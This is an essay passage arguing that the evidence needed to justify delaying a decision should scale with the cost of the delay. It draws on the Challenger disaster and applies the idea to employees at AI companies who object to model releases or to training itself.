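A poorly supported objection can still be right. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers who worried about the cold did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. But they could have weighed their worry against the very easy alternative of waiting for a warmer day. The less harm a delay would do, the less evidence an objector should need to get one. An employee who asks for four weeks should have to show more than one who asks for two days, and someone who wants the company to cancel a product should have to show much more.

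Some of the staff who spoke to Mills in November 2026 wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely. This objection would block any release, and it may still be correct. But more testing won't resolve it, because the disagreement is about whether the company should build such models at all. An employee who holds this view should argue for it openly as a matter of company policy. Likewise, an executive who believes the company must match every rival's launch should say so before asking anyone to spend a week testing the next model.
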